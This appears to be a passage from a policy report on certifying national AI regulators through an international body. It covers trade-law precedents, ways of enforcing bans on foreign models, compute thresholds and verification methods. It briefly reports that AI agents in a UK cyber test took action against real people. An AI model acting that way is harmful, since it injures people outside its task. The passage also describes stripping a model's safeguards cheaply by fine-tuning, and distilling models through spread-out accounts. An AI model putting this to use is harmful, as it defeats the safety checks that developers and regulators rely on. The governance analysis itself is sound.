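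The scheme's main weakness is its definition of a conflict diamond, which covers only stones that finance rebels against a government. In 2008, Zimbabwean soldiers killed more than 200 people in the Marange diamond fields, according to Human Rights Watch. The participants stopped exports from the area but allowed them again in 2011. The campaign group Global Witness, which had helped to create the scheme, left in protest. Changing the definition requires consensus, so governments that benefit from it can block a change. The IAIO could have a similar problem with its exemption for military AI.

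Since 2010 the European Union has required imported fish to have a certificate from the state where the fishing vessel is registered, showing that the catch was legal. If a state controls its fleet badly, the European Commission can give it a "yellow card" and a set of reforms to carry out. A state that still fails gets a "red card", and the EU bans imports of fish caught by its vessels. Sri Lanka lost access in January 2015. It strengthened its fisheries law and introduced satellite tracking for its high-seas fleet, and the EU lifted the ban in June 2016.

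Reforms don't always last. Panama received a yellow card in 2012, cleared it in 2014 and received another in 2019. More seriously, by 2025 the Commission had warned more than two dozen states but never China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet and a long record of reported illegal fishing. A ban on Chinese fish would be expensive for European processors and might provoke retaliation. The IAIO's members would face the same temptation to spare large suppliers of AI.

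EU data-protection law comes closest to certifying a regulator. The European Commission can find that another country protects personal data adequately, meaning to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies may then send personal data there as freely as within the EU. Without such a finding, they can still send data by other means, such as contracts with approved clauses, but these take more work. South Korea's talks with the EU stalled partly because its data regulator lacked independence. In 2020 South Korea changed its law to make the regulator independent and more powerful, and in December 2021 the Commission found its protection adequate.

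The Commission has been more lenient with the United States. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement for sending data there because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. The Commission approved a replacement in 2016, the court struck that down in 2020 for similar reasons, and the Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. Companies needed the transfers, so the Commission had a strong reason to find American protections good enough. Only an independent court held it to its own standard, so the IAIO would need a way for outsiders to challenge certificates it should not have issued, as well as an appeal for states it refuses.

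These cases show that exclusion can work, but they don't show how often, because the successes are better known than the cases where countries sold elsewhere. The countries that changed course each wanted a market they could not easily replace and could meet the conditions within a few years. China and the United States mostly received money, patience or repeated approval rather than exclusion.

South Korea's data law is probably the best precedent for the IAIO because the government strengthened a regulator in return for easier access, not for permission to trade at all. This suggests that a penalty milder than a complete ban might be enough for a country already close to the standard.

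### What trade law would require

Almost all large economies belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main agreements are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Both normally require members to treat similar goods or services from all other members alike. GATT also forbids most import and export bans. GATT applies to chips, while GATS probably applies to chatbot access over the internet.

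Trager and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers dispute whether trade law applies to AI, since no agreement mentions it, but they assume it does because the WTO has applied existing rules to new technologies before. They then describe AI trade restrictions as compatible with those rules at first sight. But refusing a product because of the country it comes from would normally break the rule of equal treatment, so the government imposing the ban would have to justify it under an exception.

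Their main argument is that GATT and GATS allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. The measures must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or restrict trade in disguise. WTO judges decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing four things:

- how important its aim is
- how much it contributes to that aim
- how far it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

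Trager and colleagues think protecting people from dangerous AI is clearly important enough to help justify a severe trade restriction. They expect the test as a whole to favour restrictions based on internationally agreed standards, if those restrictions reduce risk. They admit that how much a restriction contributes to protecting people, and what alternatives to it exist, depend on its design.

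The last part of the test is the hardest for country certification to meet. A developer in an uncertified state could argue that the importing government should test the developer's model instead of banning all AI from that state. The government would have to show that tests alone could not provide enough protection, for example because they miss dangers that only supervision during training would reveal. The government's argument is plausible for a frontier model but very weak for a small translation program.

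Trager and colleagues also rely on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which allows product rules for safety, national security and the prevention of deception. The agreement gives considerable weight to international standards, which they suggest the IAIO could write. This would help with robots and other goods that contain AI. But the agreement doesn't cover services, and a requirement that a foreign government have a competent regulator may not count as a rule about a product.

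The IAIO's membership rules would also matter. In 2012, in a dispute over dolphin-safe labels for tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members. The group that wrote the tuna standard admitted new members only by invitation, so its standard did not qualify. A few governments could found the IAIO, but all other WTO members would need a right to join for the IAIO's standards to qualify.

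### Shrimp, turtles and certified countries

The United States has already defended a country certification system at the WTO. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles, and American law requires many shrimp boats to fit a device that lets turtles escape. A 1989 law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles, unless the US government certified that the exporting country protected them about as well as the United States did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO after an American court ordered the government to apply the law worldwide from May 1996.

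The United States lost in October 1998, but not because it judged countries. The Appellate Body accepted that conserving turtles was a legitimate aim and that a government may sometimes make imports depend on the exporting country's policies. It objected to how the United States had done so:

- Officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one, whatever their local conditions.
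- They refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used an approved device.
- They negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained.
- They gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries about four months.
- They gave rejected countries no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal.

The United States kept the law but revised its guidelines in 1999 so that countries could qualify with a different programme if it was comparably effective. The government also offered technical help, improved its procedures and began negotiations on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia complained that this was not enough, but the Appellate Body upheld the revised system in October 2001. It held that the United States had to make serious efforts to reach an agreement but did not have to reach one.

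This is the best legal precedent for the IAIO, and more useful than the general exceptions that Trager and colleagues rely on. It supports their decision to let states meet the standards in different ways. It also shows two gaps in the proposal, which has no appeals and no exception for a careful developer in an uncertified state. If Corland, one of the invented countries used earlier, refused a Marovian model that an accredited laboratory had found safe, only because Marovia had no certificate, it would be doing what the United States did when it refused shrimp from properly equipped boats because their countries were uncertified.

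The precedent has limits. The United States defended the ban under an exception for conserving natural resources, which requires a close connection between the measure and its aim. The exception for human life and health is harder to meet because it requires the measure to be necessary. The Appellate Body also noted that the turtles migrate through American waters, which connected them to the United States. A dangerous model offered to Corland's residents has an equally clear connection to Corland. Another reason to leave out goods such as a harmless car part that a foreign engineer designed with an uncertified chatbot is that they lack this connection.

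### National security and the missing appeals body

A government could try to avoid these questions by calling AI a security matter. Trager and colleagues quote the exception in GATT and GATS for any action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". If each government could decide for itself when the exception applied, almost any restriction would be lawful.

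WTO panels have rejected that reading. The exception applies only in listed circumstances, including trade that supplies armed forces and measures taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel ruled on such a case for the first time, over Russian restrictions on goods from Ukraine passing through Russia. It held that panels can decide whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to it. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because the United States had not shown a sufficiently serious emergency.

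These rulings make the security exception a poor basis for certification in general. A ban on AI from every uncertified country would cover many friendly ones, and a fear that AI may become dangerous is not obviously an emergency in international relations. The exception fits controls on advanced chips better, particularly where the buyer might pass them to its army. Even then, a government could more easily defend denying chips to a military rival than to a peaceful country whose regulator had failed an audit.

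The United States rejected the 2022 rulings and appealed, which stopped them from taking effect. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The last judge's term ended in 2020. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing.

More than fifty WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, because the WTO's Appellate Body no longer functions. The United States has not joined them. China could therefore obtain a final ruling against a European AI ban, but probably not against an American one.

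A government that loses a final ruling normally has to change its measure but doesn't have to pay for past losses. The shrimp dispute lasted more than five years from the worldwide ban to the last decision. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop countries that are determined to found a scheme. It matters more to medium-sized countries, which depend on other governments following the rules and may hesitate to join a scheme that plainly breaks them.

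### The safest designs

The legal risk differs a great deal between the restrictions that IAIO members might adopt.

| Restriction | Strongest defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks on all models, with fewer checks for those from certified countries | Every developer can qualify | Members must justify the lighter checks |
| Ban on models from uncertified countries, except those that pass a test | The 2001 shrimp decision | Members must prove that the ban is necessary |
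| The same ban without exceptions | Security, during a real emergency | It blocks safe models along with dangerous ones |
| Ban on goods designed with uncertified AI | Very little | The goods may be harmless, and officials cannot identify them |
| Ban on selling advanced chips | Security, if an army might use them | It is hard to justify against friendly countries |

The safest design resembles the EU's data rules. Developers in a certified country would get a faster route to market, while developers elsewhere could still qualify by proving that their own models met the standard. Members would apply the same safety standard to their own companies. Any state refused a certificate would get written reasons, time to adapt and a chance to appeal. The strong version of the scheme makes restrictions compulsory, so its members would need to write these protections into the common rules, because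 an agreement among themselves cannot remove the rights of WTO members outside the scheme.

The WTO could also grant a waiver, as it did for the Kimberley Process in 2003. That would remove most of the legal doubt, but in practice waivers need consensus, so any large state that opposed the IAIO could block one. The founders could ask for a waiver later, once most AI-producing countries had joined.

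Letting every good model enter on its own merits is the legally safest design, but it gives governments a weaker incentive than a complete ban, because they lose less by neglecting their regulators. Faster approval for members' models would still be valuable to a company that updates its models every few weeks, and South Korea rebuilt its data regulator to gain a comparable advantage. Members could reserve a complete ban for frontier models whose dangers tests cannot reliably detect, since that is where they would have the best chance of proving that nothing milder would work.

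## Can AI from uncertified countries be identified and kept out?

A ban on dangerous frontier models would achieve little if officials could not recognize them. People can use a foreign model online, download it as a file or buy a domestic company's product that contains it, and customs officers would see none of these. How hard a ban is to enforce depends on the form the AI takes, and the table starts with the easiest case.

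| Form of AI | What officials can observe | What a cheater can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Service sold online by a foreign company | The seller's name, website, app and payments | The real owner, behind a local reseller |
| Product with a foreign model inside | The product's seller and that seller's records | The model's name and origin |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Public download pages and large cloud companies' catalogues | Private copies and use on people's own computers |
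| Model trained on another model's outputs | How the finished model behaves | Where the training data came from |
| Physical good designed with AI help | The good itself | Almost everything about its design |

### Hosted services and the restrictions on DeepSeek

A company that sells access to its model online has to let customers find and pay it, which also makes it visible to regulators. Regulators can order app stores, internet providers and payment companies to cut it off. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, having found the company's answers about privacy "totally insufficient", according to TechRadar's *More US government departments ban controversial AI model DeepSeek*. Determined individuals can get around such a block, but few businesses would want to depend on a service that is illegal to buy.

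Most governments have restricted only their own use of DeepSeek. Texas, New York and Virginia had banned it from state devices by 11 February 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). A policy brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2025) describes a Czech ban, and bans or warnings about government use in Australia, South Korea, Italy, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

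In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek products and other companies' services that use DeepSeek's models, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Open Magazine's *Why the US Wants DeepSeek Off Government Systems* reports that the order covers model weights as well as apps, allows exceptions for purposes such as research and testing, and does not affect private use.

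Little is known about compliance. The Pentagon banned DeepSeek after finding employees using the chatbot on work computers, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). DHS has told agencies to monitor their internet traffic, which can reveal a connection to DeepSeek's servers but not a copy of the model that a third party runs on an American server. Udinmwen calls such third-party uses a major tracking challenge (*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026).

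Private employers also have trouble keeping out prohibited AI tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that their staff used such tools. That figure includes unconfirmed suspicions, but employers control their own computers, and a national regulator would have far less control over the computers people use.

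### Products with a foreign model inside

In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer found out within hours by intercepting Cursor's internet traffic, which contained Kimi's name, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor could have avoided this discovery by using a different name in its traffic.

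Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi but said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). IAIO members would have to decide whether such a model is Chinese or American. EU guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the new model's provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. By Cursor's account, its own training took about three times as much compute as the original, so it would easily qualify as the provider. That rule would give a regulator someone to hold responsible, but the regulator would still need to test the modified model because further training doesn't necessarily remove dangerous knowledge from the original.

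Undisclosed use may be common. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committee's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

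The American rule on connected cars shows how a government can enforce such disclosure. eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the text of the rule, forbids carmakers to knowingly import or sell cars with certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The rule covers only software that directly enables wireless communication or automated driving. According to BIS, the software ban begins with model year 2027 and a similar hardware ban begins with model year 2030.

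Customs officers don't have to examine the code, because the carmaker must certify that the car contains no banned software at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. The carmaker must have records of the author, date and supplier of every proprietary addition, and BIS can ask to see them. Knowingly making a false certification is a crime, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowing. A software update requires a new certificate only if the old one has become misleading about where the software came from. A similar rule for updates would suit AI models, which developers update constantly.

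The rule exempts firmware, most open-source software and code written before 17 March 2026 that no Chinese or Russian company has since altered. The open-source exemption does not cover software that a company has modified for its own purposes and kept private. An equivalent exemption for AI would cover published weights but not a private adaptation like Composer 2.

Most information about compliance comes from the companies. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford has applied to keep importing a Lincoln model assembled in China, although Americans develop its software. Volvo, whose majority owner is the Chinese company Geely, got permission in May 2026. Popa's *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* (2026) notes that Polestar, also in the Geely group, did not get permission, even though it builds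 one of its cars in South Carolina. The Commerce Department publishes neither applications nor decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treats similar companies alike. It is too early to know how many carmakers will certify falsely, or how many of those BIS will catch.

The rule is easier to enforce than an AI ban would be, because a few large carmakers sell nearly all cars and already track their suppliers, while thousands of small software companies build products on AI models. Members could still start with large companies and with software that governments buy.

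The EU AI Act also applies to foreign companies that put an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market. It can apply to a system that runs abroad if someone uses its output in the EU. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, unless they release the model under an open-source licence and it poses no systemic risk. Regulators can contact the representative, but they may still be unable to reach the company's assets.

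There is little evidence on whether foreign providers comply, because the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. Several leading American developers signed the voluntary code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Refusing to sign is legal, because a provider can show compliance in other ways.

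### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a country can't keep the model out by stopping shipments. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs run smaller models on ordinary computers. If Corland banned an open-weight model from Marovia, it could make websites and cloud companies remove it, but existing copies would still work. The largest models need many advanced chips, so Corland could at least expect to find most large-scale use of them in data centres.

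Open models are close behind the best closed ones. Zhang (2026), in *中国开放权重与美国AI产业*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard in July 2026. Zhang puts the gap between Chinese and American frontier models at a few months. American companies have released stronger closed models since then, so the best open models are probably still some months behind, though the gap varies by task. If a closed model can already help someone make a weapon, an open one might be able to within a year.

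Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that removing a model's safeguards takes minutes and a few dozen training examples. The House committee also worries about dependence, and compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it then cost billions of dollars.

Industry has argued strongly against a ban. Zhang describes two open letters from July 2026. In one, 179 startups said that nearly half of the startups surveyed had built their products directly on Chinese open-weight models. In the other, signatories including Nvidia, Microsoft and, later, OpenAI argued that open weights lower costs and increase competition. Some signatories have a financial interest, since startups save money by using free models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them, but the House committee,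 which wants to discourage this use, agrees that it is widespread. By mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Gomes argues that a ban would push users from places regulators can inspect to places they can't. It would also hurt poorer countries, since only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the chips AI needs, and many others could not train their own model. Gomes adds that closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers removed the safeguards from one for less than $0.20 through the developer's fine-tuning service. But the developer of a closed model can screen such requests, suspend the customer or withdraw the model, which nobody can do for published weights.

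A ban on all open-weight models from uncertified countries would therefore harm honest users a lot and barely hinder criminals. A narrower ban on models that show catastrophic abilities when tested with their safeguards removed is easier to justify, but it would come too late to stop the spread of a model that is already public. Only the government of the country where the developer works can reliably require that test before release, which supports certifying governments much more than it supports import bans.

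### Models trained on other models, and goods designed with them

The House committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models through distillation. The company whose model is copied has the best evidence because it sees the requests. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to distill its Claude models and stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation. Copiers can respond by spreading their requests over many accounts.

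An official who has only the finished model would know much less. The model might write like Claude or even call itself Claude, but the web contains so much AI-written text that it could have picked up these habits without anyone deliberately copying Claude. A ban that extended to models trained on uncertified models' outputs would be almost impossible to enforce fairly. Testing what the new model can do would be more useful than trying to trace which models' outputs it was trained on.

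Physical goods designed with AI provide even less evidence of the AI used, so members should leave them out of the ban, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with goods made using CFCs but not containing them.

### Why compute thresholds erode

If members ban only frontier models, they have to decide which models count as frontier. A threshold based on training compute becomes less useful each year as algorithms improve.

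Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and a ban applies to models trained with at least 10²⁴ FLOP. Three years later, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP (10²⁴ ÷ 3³). At the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, a thousand chips would finish that run in about ten hours instead of eleven and a half days. Sixteen chips, the most the proposed halt treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, would take 27 days instead of almost two years.

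The true rate is uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues used language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the same capability would take 4.4 × 10²² FLOP after three years. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives 7 × 10²¹ to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year, which would give 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, so the present rate may be higher still.

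Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using models to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. Cheaper chips and lower prices can reduce that cost without changing the computation needed for training. Applying the same rate to training would put the computation needed after three years at 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is probably far too low. But cheaper use also weakens a ban, because more people can afford to run a copied model.

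Developers can also train a model less and let it compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that this could reduce the training compute needed for some capabilities from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, though these figures are illustrative. An importing country would also have trouble checking a model's training compute, because the weights reveal the model's size but not how long the developer trained it. Members should therefore use training compute only to choose which models to test first, and also test smaller models that perform unusually well.

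### Controlling AI through the companies that run it

Ansari's study examines how regulators could govern AI while people are using it, mostly through the companies whose computers run the models. These companies can identify customers, record how much they use, limit service to certain countries, block dangerous answers and shut off access. Ansari rated twenty such methods using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services, and found that fifteen could build on technology already in commercial use. A second person rated seven of the twenty, agreeing with Ansari on five and giving slightly more cautious ratings to the other two.

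That result is encouraging, but commercial tools may not be good enough for a regulator. Location logs, for example, show which region handled a request but not which machine did the work. Ansari also considered how each method would fare against opponents ranging from ordinary users to states, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Users who fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although a cloud company can still control their accounts. People who run open-weight models on their own computers escape these controls entirely.

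IAIO members could use the same companies to enforce an import ban. Because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, a few regulators could stop most large clouds from offering an uncertified frontier model in their catalogues. Stopping customers from uploading one themselves would be harder. A cloud company could compare uploaded files with a list of banned models, but even light fine-tuning changes the file enough to prevent an exact match. Closer inspection would expose customers' private data and trade secrets.

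### What a workable ban would cover

Members could realistically ban hosted services from uncertified countries, keep uncertified models out of government purchases and large cloud catalogues, and make big companies certify which models their products contain. But members could not reliably find private copies of open-weight models or trace models trained on the outputs of other models.

This narrower ban would still cost foreign developers money, because a company that wants paying customers has to be visible. Developers that give their weights away could lose income too. The House committee believes that Chinese companies have begun to make money from the popularity of their free models, presumably in part through paid services that a ban could reach.

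Italy's government responded to this kind of pressure from the car rule. The Italian tiremaker Pirelli warned that one of its products risked an American ban because of a large Chinese shareholder, and the government limited how many directors that shareholder could appoint, according to AsiaOne. But changing a company's governance is much easier than building an AI regulator.

The import ban would mainly encourage the few countries whose developers sell AI abroad to join, and would have less effect where the state pays developers to give their models away. Governments with no frontier AI to export would join only to keep access to members' chips and models, or to get help with regulation.

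## Who should inspect AI developers: national regulators or an international body?

Foreign governments can do little about a dangerous model once its developer has published it, so someone has to examine the developer before release. Trager and colleagues would leave this job to the developer's national regulator and have the IAIO check the regulator. Supporters of inspection treaties would send international staff to the companies and data centres.

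A national regulator can study a company's secrets without passing them abroad. But it may be lenient with a company that brings its country money and military strength, or miss a serious fault, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. International inspectors have less reason to favour the company. However, some may come from rival countries and take its secrets home, and the company's government may refuse to admit inspectors.

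There is some evidence for both worries. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American government's AI testing centre evaluates models for dangerous abilities, but it also has to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That second duty would make it awkward for the centre to announce that a leading American model was dangerous.

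Foreign testers can also lose access quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before release. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported, citing Politico, that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It had dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). A treaty would give inspectors a legal right of access that the British testers lacked, but inspectors from a rival country would face much more suspicion than those from a close ally did.

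### National regulators as a firewall

Trager and colleagues expect secrets to leak in two ways. Inspectors may learn a company's algorithms, data preparation methods or training settings, in the course of their work or by accident, and spies or hackers may copy the inspectors' records. They think such leaks would be likely if an international body inspected the most advanced companies, because judging whether a system is safe probably requires a close look at how the company built it. They therefore propose that national agencies act as a "firewall", seeing the secrets themselves and showing the IAIO only how they regulate.

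An IAIO auditor who read only a regulator's procedures couldn't tell whether its staff understood a particular model, but one who read the staff's test reports might learn some of the developer's secrets. The IAIO would have to choose how much to read, so certification reduces the conflict between secrecy and independence but doesn't remove it.

Trager and colleagues also admit that writing good standards may require secret knowledge. Some don't, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack. But suppose a company discovers how to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. A licensing threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP should then fall to 10²³ for models trained that way. The IAIO wouldn't know this unless the company's government told it, and telling it could alert rivals to the discovery.

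They suggest some partial solutions. A government could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, though other members might then be less willing to adopt it. Allied states could share more with one another and apply stricter rules among themselves. While a discovery remains inside one company, it may be enough to inform only that company's regulator. This last suggestion seems reasonable, but it makes everyone else's safety depend on one regulator's competence.

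### How the nuclear inspectorate protects intelligence

The IAEA has faced a similar problem. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency decided to use information from national intelligence services. Governments feared that sharing it would expose their sources, so the agency made staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few see the material, punished breaches and improved its security. Governments could also brief the director general and a few chosen staff in private. The agency kept its own ability to check what governments told it.

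Trager and colleagues, who include Allison Carnegie, cite a 2019 article in which she and Austin Carson argue that these protections led governments to share more with the agency. This is encouraging, but governments shared intelligence about other countries' weapons because they wanted the agency to act on it. An AI power would be sharing its own companies' secrets and might gain little in return. Trager and colleagues expect leading states to refuse in some cases where sharing would benefit the public. Confidentiality rules like the IAEA's would probably work better for a tip that another country is hiding chips than for details of a new training method.

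### What inspectors could check without seeing the model

Better verification technology could make it easier to choose between national regulators and an international body. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined how one government could check another's AI commitments without learning its secrets. They concluded that governments could not yet reliably verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so after five years of serious effort, though rules on AI weapons would still be hard to verify. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and secret military uses of AI.

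Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives some of the ratings that matter most for inspectors.

| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What equipment a data centre contains | Visit it | Usable now |
| Who is using large amounts of computing power | Read cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now |
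| Where a chip is | Time its replies to trusted servers | Near-term |
| How much computation a chip has done | Build a secure meter into it | Needs research and development |
| Whether a training run matches its description | Replay parts of it from saved records | Needs research and development |
| Whether a computation followed the rules | Run it in a sealed part of the chip | Needs research and development |

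The location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server's coded message within ten milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check doesn't expose any information about the model, but it shows only where the chip is.

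Finding out what chips are doing is harder. In one set of experiments, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If one in a hundred jobs at a general-purpose data centre were AI training, and the software misclassified 5% of each kind of job, it would raise about five false alarms for every training run it found. Researchers also haven't systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their workloads. Inspectors could use such software to decide where to look, but its results would be weak evidence of a violation.

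Records of a training run could provide better proof. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a list of the data used between them, and an inspector would repeat a few randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether the results matched the saved copies. To protect the developer's secrets, the inspector could do this on machines that both sides trust. No one has yet shown that this method can be both secure and efficient for a frontier model.

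### A test in a neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose running the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre that rival governments build and guard together. Suppose Corland wants to test the Marovian developer's model for dangerous biological knowledge, but neither government trusts the other. The developer first gives Corland a short digital fingerprint of the model. It then loads the model into the centre, and Corland loads its secret test questions. The machines confirm that the model matches the fingerprint, run the test and release only the result. Corland never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them.

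Marovia would still need to know that the test wasn't a disguised attempt to extract secrets, so Harack and colleagues call for research on ways to show that a private test does what its owner says. Corland would also need to know that the model in the centre is the one the developer uses, which requires trustworthy fingerprints from the developer's own data centres.

Some advanced chips can already produce such evidence through confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't inspect. But the versions Ansari reviewed could not yet cover many chips working together, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Harack and colleagues suggest separate devices that record fingerprints of the traffic on a data centre's network. They think engineers might build and install these in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips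 would take years. Rivals could also make the devices jointly, using older manufacturing technology, while no one can fully inspect a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

Whistleblowers could help sooner. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, recommends protecting employees so that they can credibly confirm or dispute their employers' claims. Harack and colleagues note that governments can set up checks based on people relatively quickly, but they would not let an agreement depend on these checks alone, because people can be unreliable and may reveal secrets. Whistleblowers would be most useful for telling inspectors which data centre to visit.

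In the latest work, from November 2026, Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, discussed verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They concluded that finding arrangements acceptable to both the United States and China would take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. For now, visiting a rival's data centres is the best-developed way for outsiders to verify its claims, but also one of the most intrusive.

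Research on these tools would be worthwhile whichever approach governments choose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that many of them would also help national regulators. If a regulator used them, an IAIO auditor could check its tamper-resistant records instead of relying on its word.

### Could national bodies pass an audit now?

The firewall argument requires competent national regulators. Under the standards Trager and colleagues sketch, a regulator would need to know about every frontier training run, confirm which hardware it used and stop a company that broke the rules. It is not clear that any of the main candidates can do all of this.

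| Body | Power over developers | Resources | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own | About $80 million a year | By agreement |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | None of its own | $10 million a year | By agreement |
| EU AI Office | Can restrict models and recommend fines | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models | Legal right |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can keep a service from the Chinese public | Unclear | Legal right for many public services |

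Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most experienced tester, but it is a research body inside a government department. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Auditors of the United Kingdom would therefore have to ask which other agency could act on the institute's findings.

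The institute has also had trouble with its own security. During a cyber test, AI agents with internet access took action against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring tests in real time. It resumed most testing within about two months of reporting the incident. The institute's openness is reassuring, but an auditor would need to examine both how safely regulators run tests and how well they judge the results.

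The American centre has far fewer resources, although it oversees the largest AI industry. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre had no permanent head in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its AI safety research. According to two former officials, the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. The centre still publishes draft guidance, including a document on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks (NIST), but an auditor could hardly treat the centre as independent.

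Under a June 2026 presidential order, the US government can ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that independent research centres with security clearance assess the models. They would catch some errors, but foreign auditors still could not read the standard.

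A legal duty to submit models would help only if testers had enough staff and the power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed American framework that would make tests compulsory but would not let the testing centre block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release. A small agency testing several large models at once might often miss that deadline.

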